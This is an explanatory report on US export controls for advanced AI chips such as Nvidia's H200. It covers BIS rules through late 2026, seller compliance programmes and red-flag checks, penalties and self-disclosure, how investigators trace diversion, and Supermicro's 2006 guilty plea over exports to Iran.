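# Export Compliance at AI Chip Sellers and What Its Weaknesses Reveal About Diversion Risk

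## How AI chips are sold and what export law asks of the seller

Export compliance is the work a company does to keep its sales within export law. The company must work out which of its products need a licence, for which countries and which buyers, and check that customers are who they claim to be. For sellers of advanced AI chips, the most important law is the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, the EAR have required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the purpose is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, both military and civilian.

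Officials see little of AI chip sales directly. The seller takes the order, deals with the customer and arranges delivery, so much of the practical enforcement depends on the seller's export compliance programme, which consists of the staff, rules, screening, audits and records it uses to follow export law. If the programme is weak, chips can reach a forbidden buyer through a sale whose paperwork looks ordinary.

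### The path of one chip

The H200 is a data-centre processor from the American company Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia does not run its own chip factories. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan. TSMC is therefore the first company to hold the chip. It knows that Nvidia placed the order but ordinarily knows nothing about later buyers.

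US law already applies to the chip at this point, even if it has never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that goods made abroad with US components or US technology may still fall under the EAR, and advanced chips depend heavily on US technology.

Nvidia then sells the chip to a server maker, which typically mounts eight of them in one machine. Nvidia may know the intended customer for a large order, but for a small one it may have only what the server maker tells it. The server maker knows who is buying the finished machine, and if it ships from a plant in California it is normally the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide and control the sending of goods out of the country. A plant in Taiwan that ships the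 same server to Malaysia re-exports it, and a Malaysian company that hands it to another company in Malaysia makes an in-country transfer. Licence requirements can apply to all three.

Many servers go next to a reseller, which may hold them for only a few days and is often the only party that knows the next buyer. The server maker knows only what the reseller chooses to tell it. Paperwork most easily goes wrong at this step, because the EAR define the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and expressly exclude forwarding agents and intermediaries. A purchaser can be the end user, but not if it plans to resell the servers. A seller that lists such a reseller as the end user has checked the reseller instead of the company that will use the servers.

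The last holder may be a cloud company, which installs and operates the servers in a data centre and rents out their computing power. Its tenants run their own programs on the servers, and may do so from another country without ever touching a chip. The server maker has no ordinary commercial reason to see the list of tenants.

Each company has a clear view of only one link in the supply chain. Nvidia has the most commercial power and can refuse to supply anyone, but it is furthest from the end user. The reseller, which is closest to the end user, may be a small foreign firm that US authorities find hard to reach.

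### The US controls from 2022 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls, which covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items. A restricted chip therefore remains subject to the licence requirement when it is built into a server.

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 2022 rule set a threshold of 4,800, but only for chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in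 October 2023, in one of three rules summarised in the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever they operate.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it only in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes the time between as one of uncertainty about which provisions still applied. Another BIS rule from January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remains in force. It requires contract chipmakers and packaging firms, which are at the start of the supply chain, to presume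 that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the presumption is rebutted in one of a few permitted ways.

Licensed sales to China began with a change of policy in January 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions are heavy:

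- The processing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- Sales to China may not delay orders from customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The applicant must describe how the buyer screens its own users, and must list any remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

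The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a chip for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States first, and AsiaOne reports a 25 per cent tariff on that import.

In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Deliveries followed in August. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing, however, was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on US technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of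 licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason.

AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. That number seems inconsistent with the $2.4 billion revenue figure, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not booked most of that stock as sales to China, or the count is wrong.

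The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. It also brought large-scale renting of computing power under control for the first time in express terms. For a chip of the H200's class, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

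| Transaction | What the EAR require |
|---|---|
| Export from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the seller meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Re-export to China from any other country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Sale to a Chinese company's own data centre outside China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Sale to a local company in one of the five named countries | Licence |
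| Sale to a US company's operation in one of those five countries | No destination licence, but the seller must report the sale |
| Sale to a data centre anywhere that the seller knows will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Sale to a local company in, say, Germany, with no such tenants | Normally no licence |

Licence applications to export more powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's newer generations, still face a presumption of denial. How a sale should be judged depends heavily on its date. For most of the time since 2022, a server maker could in practice sell to a genuine Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence, and no official reviewed the buyer beforehand.

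### Diversion, lawful sales and rented computing power

Diversion means sending a controlled product to a user, use or country other than the one declared or permitted. A server sold to a Malaysian telecoms company and still running in its data centre has been exported but not diverted. If the company forwards the server to Shenzhen, that is diversion, even if the buyer there might have obtained a licence for the same chip by applying. Goods can also be diverted without crossing a border, for instance when a local company hands its servers to a Chinese company's local subsidiary.

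Remote renting is harder to classify. A Chinese company that rents time on H200s in Malaysia gets much of the benefit of owning them, while the chips stay at the location declared in the export paperwork. The November 2026 rule requires a licence once the computing power provided to companies with a parent or headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo exceeds 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites. The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre begins renting computing power above the threshold to Chinese tenants a year after delivery, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies,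 and gives existing providers 90 days to obtain a licence.

The legal status of renting before the new control is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the control as a way to stop companies from getting around restrictions that already existed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". So for sales made before the control, evidence that a customer served Chinese tenants is not by itself evidence of diversion. It may still be a reason to ask where the chips are, since a company whose business is serving Chinese customers has an obvious motive to move the chips closer to them.

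### What it means to know

Much of the seller's duty depends on what it knows. The remote-access control applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and a separate prohibition bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" has a wider meaning than in ordinary speech. It includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials and courts can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately tries to avoid learning the facts.

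Suppose a server maker in California gets an order for 200 AI servers from a company in Southeast Asia. The customer registered four months ago, has no data centre and wants delivery to a freight warehouse. It also asks whether the server maker can send engineers to Shenzhen to help with installation. One of the engineers points this out to the sales manager, who tells him not to put it in writing and ships the order. Although nobody has told the manager that the servers are going to China, he very probably has knowledge of it in the legal sense, because he had these facts and deliberately avoided learning more.

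This standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and targets wilful blindness, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. The main US law against foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through agents and ask no questions. The parallel is close because chip sellers also work through intermediaries who can withhold awkward facts.

A seller can ordinarily rely on what a customer tells it and does not have to investigate every customer. That changes when a red flag appears, meaning a fact about the customer or order that suggests possible diversion. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, makes looking for red flags the first step, and a seller that finds one must inquire before going ahead. The seller also may not protect itself by telling staff to stop passing on information.

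The definition is unclear in two ways. First, it lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, which sounds like a test of what a careful person would have realised, but the text that follows describes actual awareness. A seller that was merely careless can therefore argue that the definition doesn't cover it. Second, it is unclear whose awareness counts. Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against the manufacturer Amplifier Research, pointed out that the EAR do not specify when a company knows something, or whether it is treated as knowing everything each employee knows. In a large firm, the salesperson may know the customer's plans while the compliance officer sees only a form that shows no problems.

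### Deceived, negligent or complicit

When investigators find restricted servers in China and the sales records end at a reseller in Singapore, the seller may have played any of several roles in the diversion.

The seller may have checked the customer, followed up on what looked odd, and been deceived by false answers good enough to satisfy a competent reviewer. That makes it a victim of the diversion, although BIS can bring some civil cases without proving any state of mind.

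A negligent seller fails to make the checks that an order calls for. It may screen the reseller's name against official lists but never ask who will use the servers, or it may ask but have too few staff to read the answers. It does not want the chips to reach China, but if they do, a reasonable inquiry might have prevented it.

A seller is complicit if its people knew, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, where the goods were going and helped the sale or let it proceed. The sales manager in the example was complicit, although to an outsider his conduct would look much like carelessness. Criminal charges require more than knowledge as the EAR defines it, because prosecutors must show that the accused acted wilfully.

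The distinction is hard to draw from shipping records, because the records look much the same for all of these sellers: an approved customer, a signed statement about the end user and a delivery to a permitted country. Most of the evidence that separates them is internal, such as messages between sales and compliance staff, questions that staff asked or dropped, and how the company treated an employee who raised a concern. Outsiders seldom see this evidence before a prosecution or a settlement.

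A single company can fit more than one description. Its salespeople may conspire with a buyer and lie to their own compliance department, which is too understaffed to notice, while the directors believe the company is following the rules. The description can also change over time. A seller that an intermediary fooled in March may have been a victim, but if it reads in June that the intermediary's servers have turned up in China and fills the next order without asking about them, it can no longer say it was deceived.

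## How regulators, prosecutors and outside investigators judge a compliance programme

The EAR forbid certain exports but do not require a company to have an export compliance programme. The quality of a company's programme still affects whether prosecutors bring charges and how large any penalty is, and the programme's files can help to show whether the seller was deceived, careless or complicit.

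BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* describe eight elements of an effective programme and include a checklist for companies to audit themselves. BIS wrote the guidelines for exporters of all kinds, before the AI chip controls existed, so they contain nothing about data centres or cloud tenants. BIS still uses them as the standard when it weighs a company's programme in a penalty case.

### The eight elements

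BIS considers management commitment the most important element. It suggests that the chief executive sign a yearly statement that the company will make no sale that breaks the export rules, and that all employees sign an acknowledgement. In its guidelines, BIS also warns against putting sales managers in charge of compliance and against making compliance staff too junior to have access to senior officers. A company can sign statements without giving its compliance staff real authority, so an assessor would ask for the organisation chart, the compliance budget, the ratio of compliance staff to orders reviewed, and the records of a case in which compliance stopped a sale that the sales department wanted. If a company has sold AI servers to new resellers for three years and has no such case, its compliance staff probably cannot stop a sale.

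In a risk assessment, a company identifies which of its products need licences, which offices handle the orders, and which customers and shipping routes carry a risk of diversion. BIS's *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)*, the agency's current summary of the elements of a compliance programme, recommends doing one at least once a year. Reviewers can judge the assessment by comparing the dated document with the company's sales figures. If sales to Southeast Asian resellers tripled in a year but the assessment repeats last year's text, the company has not examined its most important risk.

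Export authorisation is the daily work of classifying products, deciding which sales need a licence and screening everyone involved against US lists of restricted parties. BIS advises screening when the order arrives and again before shipment. It also wants any employee to be able to put a questionable order on hold, with a clear rule about who may release it. An assessor would sample orders and ask for the screening result, any hold, and who lifted it and why. The reasons matter most. A log of 400 holds, all released within the hour with the comment "OK", suggests that the software is flagging orders but the reviewers aren't examining them. Even careful screening only compares names and addresses with those on the lists, and a company registered last month won't be on any list yet.

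Recordkeeping is the easiest element to test. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including any re-export or diversion the company knows of. BIS advises keeping some papers the law does not require, such as the reasoning behind a product's classification, because they help prove diligence. An assessor can pick one shipment and ask for the order, the end-use statement, the screening record, the invoice and the air waybill. Chat messages are harder to recover, and staff may discuss awkward questions only there. According to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*, companies that want credit from prosecutors must also retain messages sent on platforms that delete them automatically.

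BIS recommends basic export training for everyone and detailed training for people with export duties. Attendance logs show only that a course took place. To find out whether it had any effect, an assessor would ask a few salespeople what would make them stop an order, and check whether the course material changed when the chip rules did.

BIS wants an audit of the whole programme at least once a year, with smaller audits of single units in between and an outside auditor from time to time. Auditors should interview staff and check whether their work matches the written procedures. An assessor would ask for the audit reports, which BIS advises keeping for at least five years, and for proof that the company fixed the problems they identified. The reports can also count against a company. If auditors reported in both 2023 and 2024 that nobody was checking resellers' customers, management can't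 later claim it was unaware of the gap.

To handle violations, a company needs a channel for reporting suspicions, protection for the people who use it, a procedure for investigating, and a way to decide whether to tell the government. Reviewers can judge these from the log of reports, what the company did about each one, and how it treated the employee who made it. At a large exporter, an empty log more likely means that staff don't use the channel than that they have never had a suspicion.

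The last element is upkeep, which means that the company writes its procedures into a manual and revises it as the rules and the business change. The manual's revision history shows whether the company has done this. For example, if a server maker's manual still lists Malaysia in December 2026 as a destination that doesn't require a licence, it has been wrong since 19 November.

American companies can have BIS review their written programme once for free, usually within 30 days. A good review is weak evidence that the programme works, since BIS sees only the document. Other help may be getting scarcer. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from the think tank CSIS, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

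### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May 2025 alongside the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, told chip sellers in much more detail what BIS expected of them. It contains eleven red flags, seven due diligence steps and a list of facts to collect from customers. The guidance left sellers with more of the checking. "The onus is now on companies to be much more vigilant," former BIS official Thea Kendler said, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official Chip Guidance Signals Significant Increase in Compliance Expectations* (2025).

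Two of the red flags concern the customer's history. One applies to a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and the other to a customer that did receive them but has ordered significantly more since. In both cases, the new demand may really come from a Chinese buyer. But demand for AI chips has grown enormously since 2022 for reasons unrelated to smuggling, so together the two flags fit almost every honest buyer and are very weak evidence of diversion on their own.

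Most of the other red flags concern the customer's identity and address. They include a home address on an order too large for personal use, little or no online presence, an address shared with a party on a restricted list, and an end user whose premises are a law office or a virtual office. Another flag is a shipment to a business with no use for the goods, such as a freight forwarder. The seller should also be suspicious if it cannot find out where the servers will run or where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and if the purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence.

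The remaining two flags are about data centres. A data centre should be able to affirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the equipment, and a cloud provider should be able to affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The due diligence steps follow the same lines. For a new customer, especially one outside a group of mostly allied countries, the seller should:

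- check when the company was incorporated, and in particular whether that was after October 2022;
- trace its ownership to the ultimate parent;
- ask whether its line of business fits the order;
- tell it, before doing business, which destinations need a licence;
- get a signed certification naming the end user and the end use;
- get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers;
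- look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

Checking the data centre's capacity is perhaps the most useful of these tests, because a false answer is easier to catch. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100 of them need about a megawatt before cooling. An engineer can compare that with the site's power supply. BIS recommends that suppliers confirm the answers by visiting the data centre or using independent auditors.

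Certifications are weaker because a smuggler will sign one. Still, a dishonest customer who signs has put a specific lie in writing, which helps a prosecutor later, and the certification helps an honest seller show that it asked. BIS adds that a customer's unwillingness to sign may be a red flag.

A seller that skips one of the steps in the guidance does not break the law by doing so, because the guidance is not a regulation. However, Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a seller ignores a red flag and the sale turns out to be a violation, BIS may use the ignored flag as evidence that the seller had reason to know. BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

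Since May 2025 BIS has tightened the law around the red flags. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that for licensed sales to China under the January 2026 policy, the exporter must confirm that no banned end user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance on ownership, summarised in the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*. According to the guidance, the licence requirement for companies with a parent in China had moved to the AI Diffusion Rule but stayed in effect even while BIS was not enforcing that rule. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes that the seller must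 look past its immediate customer to the end user's ultimate parent. Whether a sale needs a licence now often depends on who owns the end user, and since the November 2026 rule on remote access it also often depends on a cloud provider's tenants.

### One order, from first check to decision

In this invented example, a server maker in California receives an order in December 2026 from a reseller in Manila. The reseller wants 24 servers, each with eight H200 chips, at $300,000 a server, or $7.2 million in total. It offers to pay half in advance and asks for delivery before the end of the month. Exporting these chips to the Philippines doesn't require a licence by default, so no official will look at the order unless the server maker finds a reason to apply for one.

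The compliance officer opens a file and goes through the eleven red flags.

| Red flag | What the file shows |
|---|---|
| No advanced chips before October 2022 | Present: the reseller dates from February 2026 |
| Significant rise in orders since October 2022 | Not applicable to a new company |
| Home address | Absent: the address is an office |
| Little or no online presence | Present: a single web page with no named staff |
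| Unknown installation site or parent | Present: site "to be confirmed", and the owner is a holding company with unnamed shareholders |
| Consignee with no use for the chips | Present: delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse |
| Address shared with a restricted party | Absent: no match |
| End user without premises of its own | Unknown: the order names no end user |
| Purchaser in a country that needs a licence | Absent |
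| Data centre unable to affirm its capacity | Unknown: the order names no data centre |
| Cloud provider unable to affirm who its users are | Unknown |

The file shows four red flags, but counting them doesn't help much. The reseller is new and has a poor website, which is true of many honest start-ups. The three unknowns are more serious, because the server maker cannot say who will use $7.2 million of equipment or where. Shipping now would be what BIS calls self-blinding. The server maker also has no good reason to refuse the order, since it has not asked the reseller anything yet, so the officer puts the order on hold and makes inquiries.

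She asks for the business licence, the shareholders up to the ultimate parent, the end user's name and contract, and the installation address. She also tells the reseller which destinations need a licence. When the reseller names a data centre, she contacts the operator herself, using contact details she found independently, and asks whether the end user has space there and whether the site can supply about 240 kilowatts plus cooling.

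Suppose the answers are good. The end user is a Philippine cloud company founded in 2019, with local owners and published accounts. It has a signed lease at the data centre, where the operator confirms 400 kilowatts of spare capacity. The reseller's shareholders are two former employees of a local telecoms company, and they agree to direct delivery. The cloud company affirms that none of its tenants has headquarters or a parent company in China. The 24 servers come to about 3 million TPP, a quarter of the remote-access threshold, but the officer still needs the answer about tenants because the company's existing capacity would also count towards the threshold. She approves the order on condition that an independent auditor checks the serial numbers after installation. She also records in the file the innocent explanation she now has for why the reseller is only ten months old.

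Suppose instead that the data centre has only 100 kilowatts free and its manager has never heard of the end user. The officer points this out, and the next morning the reseller names a different site and offers a higher price if the servers ship that week. The server maker should refuse, because the customer appears to have made a false statement and a new signed form would not change that. If the company shipped the servers and they went to China, BIS could argue that it was aware of a high probability of diversion.

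In the hardest case, which lies between these, the end user exists and the site can run the servers, but nobody will say who owns the holding company. If the ultimate parent is in China, the sale needs a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Under BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller that still has reason for concern after its inquiry should either drop the sale or give BIS all the facts in a licence application.

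### The Justice Department's three questions

If the server maker had shipped the servers based on the first file and investigators had later found them in Shenzhen, prosecutors might have become involved. Prosecutors judge compliance programmes using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which Mondaq says still guided assessments in 2026. They ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and gives it enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

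In this case they would judge the design largely from the order form and the written procedures. If the form had no field for the end user, or the procedures let staff record a reseller as the end user, the fault is in the design. To judge resources and authority, they would ask how many orders the compliance officer had to review that week, whether she could see the sales team's correspondence with the customer, and whether a sales manager could overrule her. Under the 2024 criteria, they would also compare what the company spends on finding business with what it spends on detecting risk, which is awkward for a server maker whose sales have grown much faster than its compliance staff.

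The hardest question to answer is whether a programme works in practice. One diverted shipment does not prove that it failed, and the Justice Department accepts that no programme prevents every offence. Prosecutors therefore look at whether anyone noticed the problem, how long the company took to act, and whether it found the root cause. They assess the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so improvements made in between can help. Marnee Rand of the department told a conference in March 2026 that companies should begin improvements as soon as the facts emerge rather than wait for settlement talks, according to Mondaq.

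The criteria also direct prosecutors to ask whether a company has learned from misconduct at other companies in its industry and region, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, points out. AI chip sellers now have plenty of cases to learn from. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) found that US prosecutions in late 2025 and early 2026 shared a feature that the May 2025 guidance had described, the use of intermediaries in third countries to hide a Chinese destination. A seller that had not changed its reseller checks by the middle of 2026 would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such a scheme.

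A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit, even when they disobey its instructions. A good compliance programme is therefore not a legal defence, but it influences whether prosecutors charge the company, what kind of settlement they offer, how large a fine they seek and whether they insist on outside monitoring.

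### Penalties and self-disclosure

Most export violations never reach a prosecutor. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* sets out how the agency settles civil cases. BIS may take no action, send a warning letter, require training and other improvements without a fine, or seek a civil penalty. It may also refer the case to the Justice Department or deny a company the right to export, which could damage a server maker more than any fine.

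The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $374,474, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It normally rises with inflation every year, but a White House budget office memorandum, OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, stopped the 2026 increase. The fixed sum hardly matters for AI servers, because twice the price of a single $300,000 server is $600,000.

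Within that maximum, BIS starts from a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. If the server maker exported the 24 servers in one unlawful shipment, the limits on the base amount would be:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Company did not disclose it | $7.2 million | $14.4 million |

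BIS then adjusts the amount, and the compliance programme is one of the factors that can move it up or down. BIS considers whether the programme existed at the time, whether it suited the company's risks, how far it followed the eight elements, and whether it uncovered the problem and prevented further violations. There is no fixed discount. The older *Export Compliance Guidelines* still promise "great weight" for a programme with all the elements and for a self-disclosure, but that phrase does not appear in the current penalty guidance, which BIS (2024) revised in September 2024.

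A programme probably matters less to whether BIS calls the case egregious. BIS decides that mainly by looking at whether the seller acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the purposes of export control. Advanced chips that reach China without a licence will count against the seller on harm whatever its state of mind, so much of the argument will be about recklessness and knowledge. The programme's records are evidence on both, and can help either BIS or the seller.

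The 2024 revision also made it an aggravating factor for a company to find a significant violation and deliberately not disclose it. This is Factor D in the revised list, and individual characteristics have become Factor E. But the passage on egregious cases gives substantial weight to "Factor D" and calls it "individual characteristics". This looks like a renumbering mistake, and it leaves some doubt about whether a deliberate failure to disclose can itself help to make a case egregious.

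Small transactions can still bring large penalties. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, committing 18 violations over three years. The settlement included a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended. The penalty was far smaller than what Cadence and Applied Materials paid, but it was more than four times the value of the goods, so BIS either treated the case as egregious or adjusted the base amount sharply upwards.

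A company can earn credit for a voluntary self-disclosure only if BIS receives it before the government has learned substantially the same thing from someone else and begun to inquire. Senior management must authorise the disclosure. A company that needs time to investigate can send a short first notice and the full account later.

Prosecutors now offer companies a greater reward for disclosing export offences. The Justice Department adopted a new corporate enforcement policy in March 2026 and confirmed the same month that it covers export control offences, according to Faegre Drinker's *The New DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Previously, a company that disclosed an export offence, cooperated fully and put things right could expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine. Now the presumption is that prosecutors will decline to prosecute such a company, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms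 New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that putting things right includes analysing the root cause, disciplining those responsible and keeping proper records.

This makes disclosures hard for outsiders to interpret. A company that reports four violations may have a better programme than a rival that reports none, because someone at the company found the violations and management agreed to report them. The people who must authorise a disclosure may be the people whose conduct it would expose, and if they think BIS will never find out, they have a reason to stay silent.

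### How investigators get the facts

Officials usually start with the seller's records. Government agencies may inspect export records whenever they think it necessary and can cite a company that fails to produce them. They can also see the declarations that companies file for shipments leaving the United States. In a criminal case, investigators can use subpoenas and search warrants to obtain emails and phones, which is often the only way to learn what staff believed about a customer. But the records tend to stop at the first foreign reseller, and US officials may need help from local authorities to trace a shipment further.

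An end-use check tests whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS conducts many of these checks through its Sentinel Program, which sends specially trained agents abroad. If an agent finds 24 servers with the right serial numbers in the right racks, that is strong evidence that nobody had diverted them by that day. It is not evidence about the following month, and it reveals little about who is using the servers over the internet, since remote use by a Chinese tenant would not be visible in the room. If the servers are missing, the visit proves that something is wrong, but not that the seller knew. Visits also depend on cooperation from the host country and the customer, and on officials following up on what they find. In November 2026 House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia,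 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

As a condition of a settlement, BIS can require a company to audit itself or have a qualified outsider do it. An auditor sees the programme from the inside and can follow an order from the first email to the delivery. But this kind of audit comes after a violation, the settlement sets its scope, and the results are seldom public.

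Officials also send sellers information that affects how investigators later judge them. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes July 2024 guidance on how BIS alerts companies to risky parties. BIS may send a letter pointing out a red flag, or a stronger "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a named customer, product or use. A seller with such a letter on file can't claim it didn't know what the letter said. Investigators putting together a timeline will want to compare the letter's date with the dates of later shipments early on.

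Journalists, short sellers and researchers cannot compel anyone to answer, so they depend on what is public, what they can buy and what people tell them. Their work can be useful enough that the same BIS guidance urged exporters to check customers on the website of the Trade Integrity Project, an outside research effort that uses customs data to flag companies shipping high-priority goods to Russia. Commercial data companies offer shipment records from several countries, which can show the sender, receiver, date, value and sometimes a description of the product.

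Shipments to China are much harder to trace. China's customs service publishes only totals by product and country, which can't link a particular server to its sender, and the United States keeps individual export declarations confidential. Investigators often have to rely on records from the countries in between, where the product codes for AI servers also cover ordinary computers and the descriptions may be vague or false. Even a good record shows only that one company sent another a shipment described as servers, not whether the boxes contained restricted chips or what the original seller knew. Smuggled shipments may not appear in the data at all.

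Company registers are better for answering the identity questions in the May 2025 guidance. For a small fee, anyone can usually look up a Singapore company's incorporation date, directors, shareholders and registered address. If a reseller was incorporated two months before its first large order and shares a director with a Chinese cloud company, the seller could have found that out, and an investigator will ask why it didn't. Registers are less good at showing who really controls a company, because the listed shareholder may be a nominee or another company in a more secretive jurisdiction. A shared address proves little, since one corporate services firm in Singapore can host thousands of companies.

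Former employees can say whether the compliance team could stop a sale, what the sales staff said about a customer, and whether managers ignored a warning, none of which these records contain. They are also the hardest sources for readers to check. Some left on bad terms, some saw only one office, and most describe how things were before they left. Their accounts are stronger evidence if several people who don't know one another describe the same events, or if documents support them.

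The investigator's interests also matter. A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and profits if its accusations push the price down before it buys them back. That profit pays for months of research that a newspaper might not fund, but it also gives the short seller a motive to present every ambiguous fact in the worst light. This motive does not make the facts wrong, and other people can check them by looking up the same customs entries and company records. Hindenburg Research, a short seller, used all of these sources in its August 2024 report on the server maker Supermicro.

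## Supermicro's record up to 2024 and the Hindenburg report

Super Micro Computer, usually called Supermicro, builds servers in San Jose, California. Charles Liang, his wife Sara Liu and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded it in 1993, and Liang is still chief executive. Its customers include cloud companies, data centres and resellers. Demand for AI servers raised its market value from about $2 billion at the end of 2021 to $35 billion in August 2024. By then the company had a criminal conviction for an export offence.

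### The Iran plea

In September 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to exporting computer parts to Iran without a licence. According to LawFuel's *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items*, a reprint of the prosecutors' press release, Supermicro admitted that around the start of 2002 it sold 300 motherboards for $27,600 to Super Net, a company in Dubai, knowing that they would go on to Iran. The fine was $150,000.

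Supermicro paid $125,400 to settle a civil case that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought over other shipments, according to Burns's (2006) *Supermicro Pays the Price for Illegal Exports to Iran*, a post on Export Law Blog. BIS's *Final Decision and Order* against Super Net describes six shipments of servers, motherboards and computer cases between September 2001 and March 2003. The order does not name the American supplier, but the dates and goods match the charges against Supermicro. The US Treasury collected another $179,327 and noted that Supermicro had not disclosed the violation voluntarily, according to Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. The three penalties came to about $455,000.

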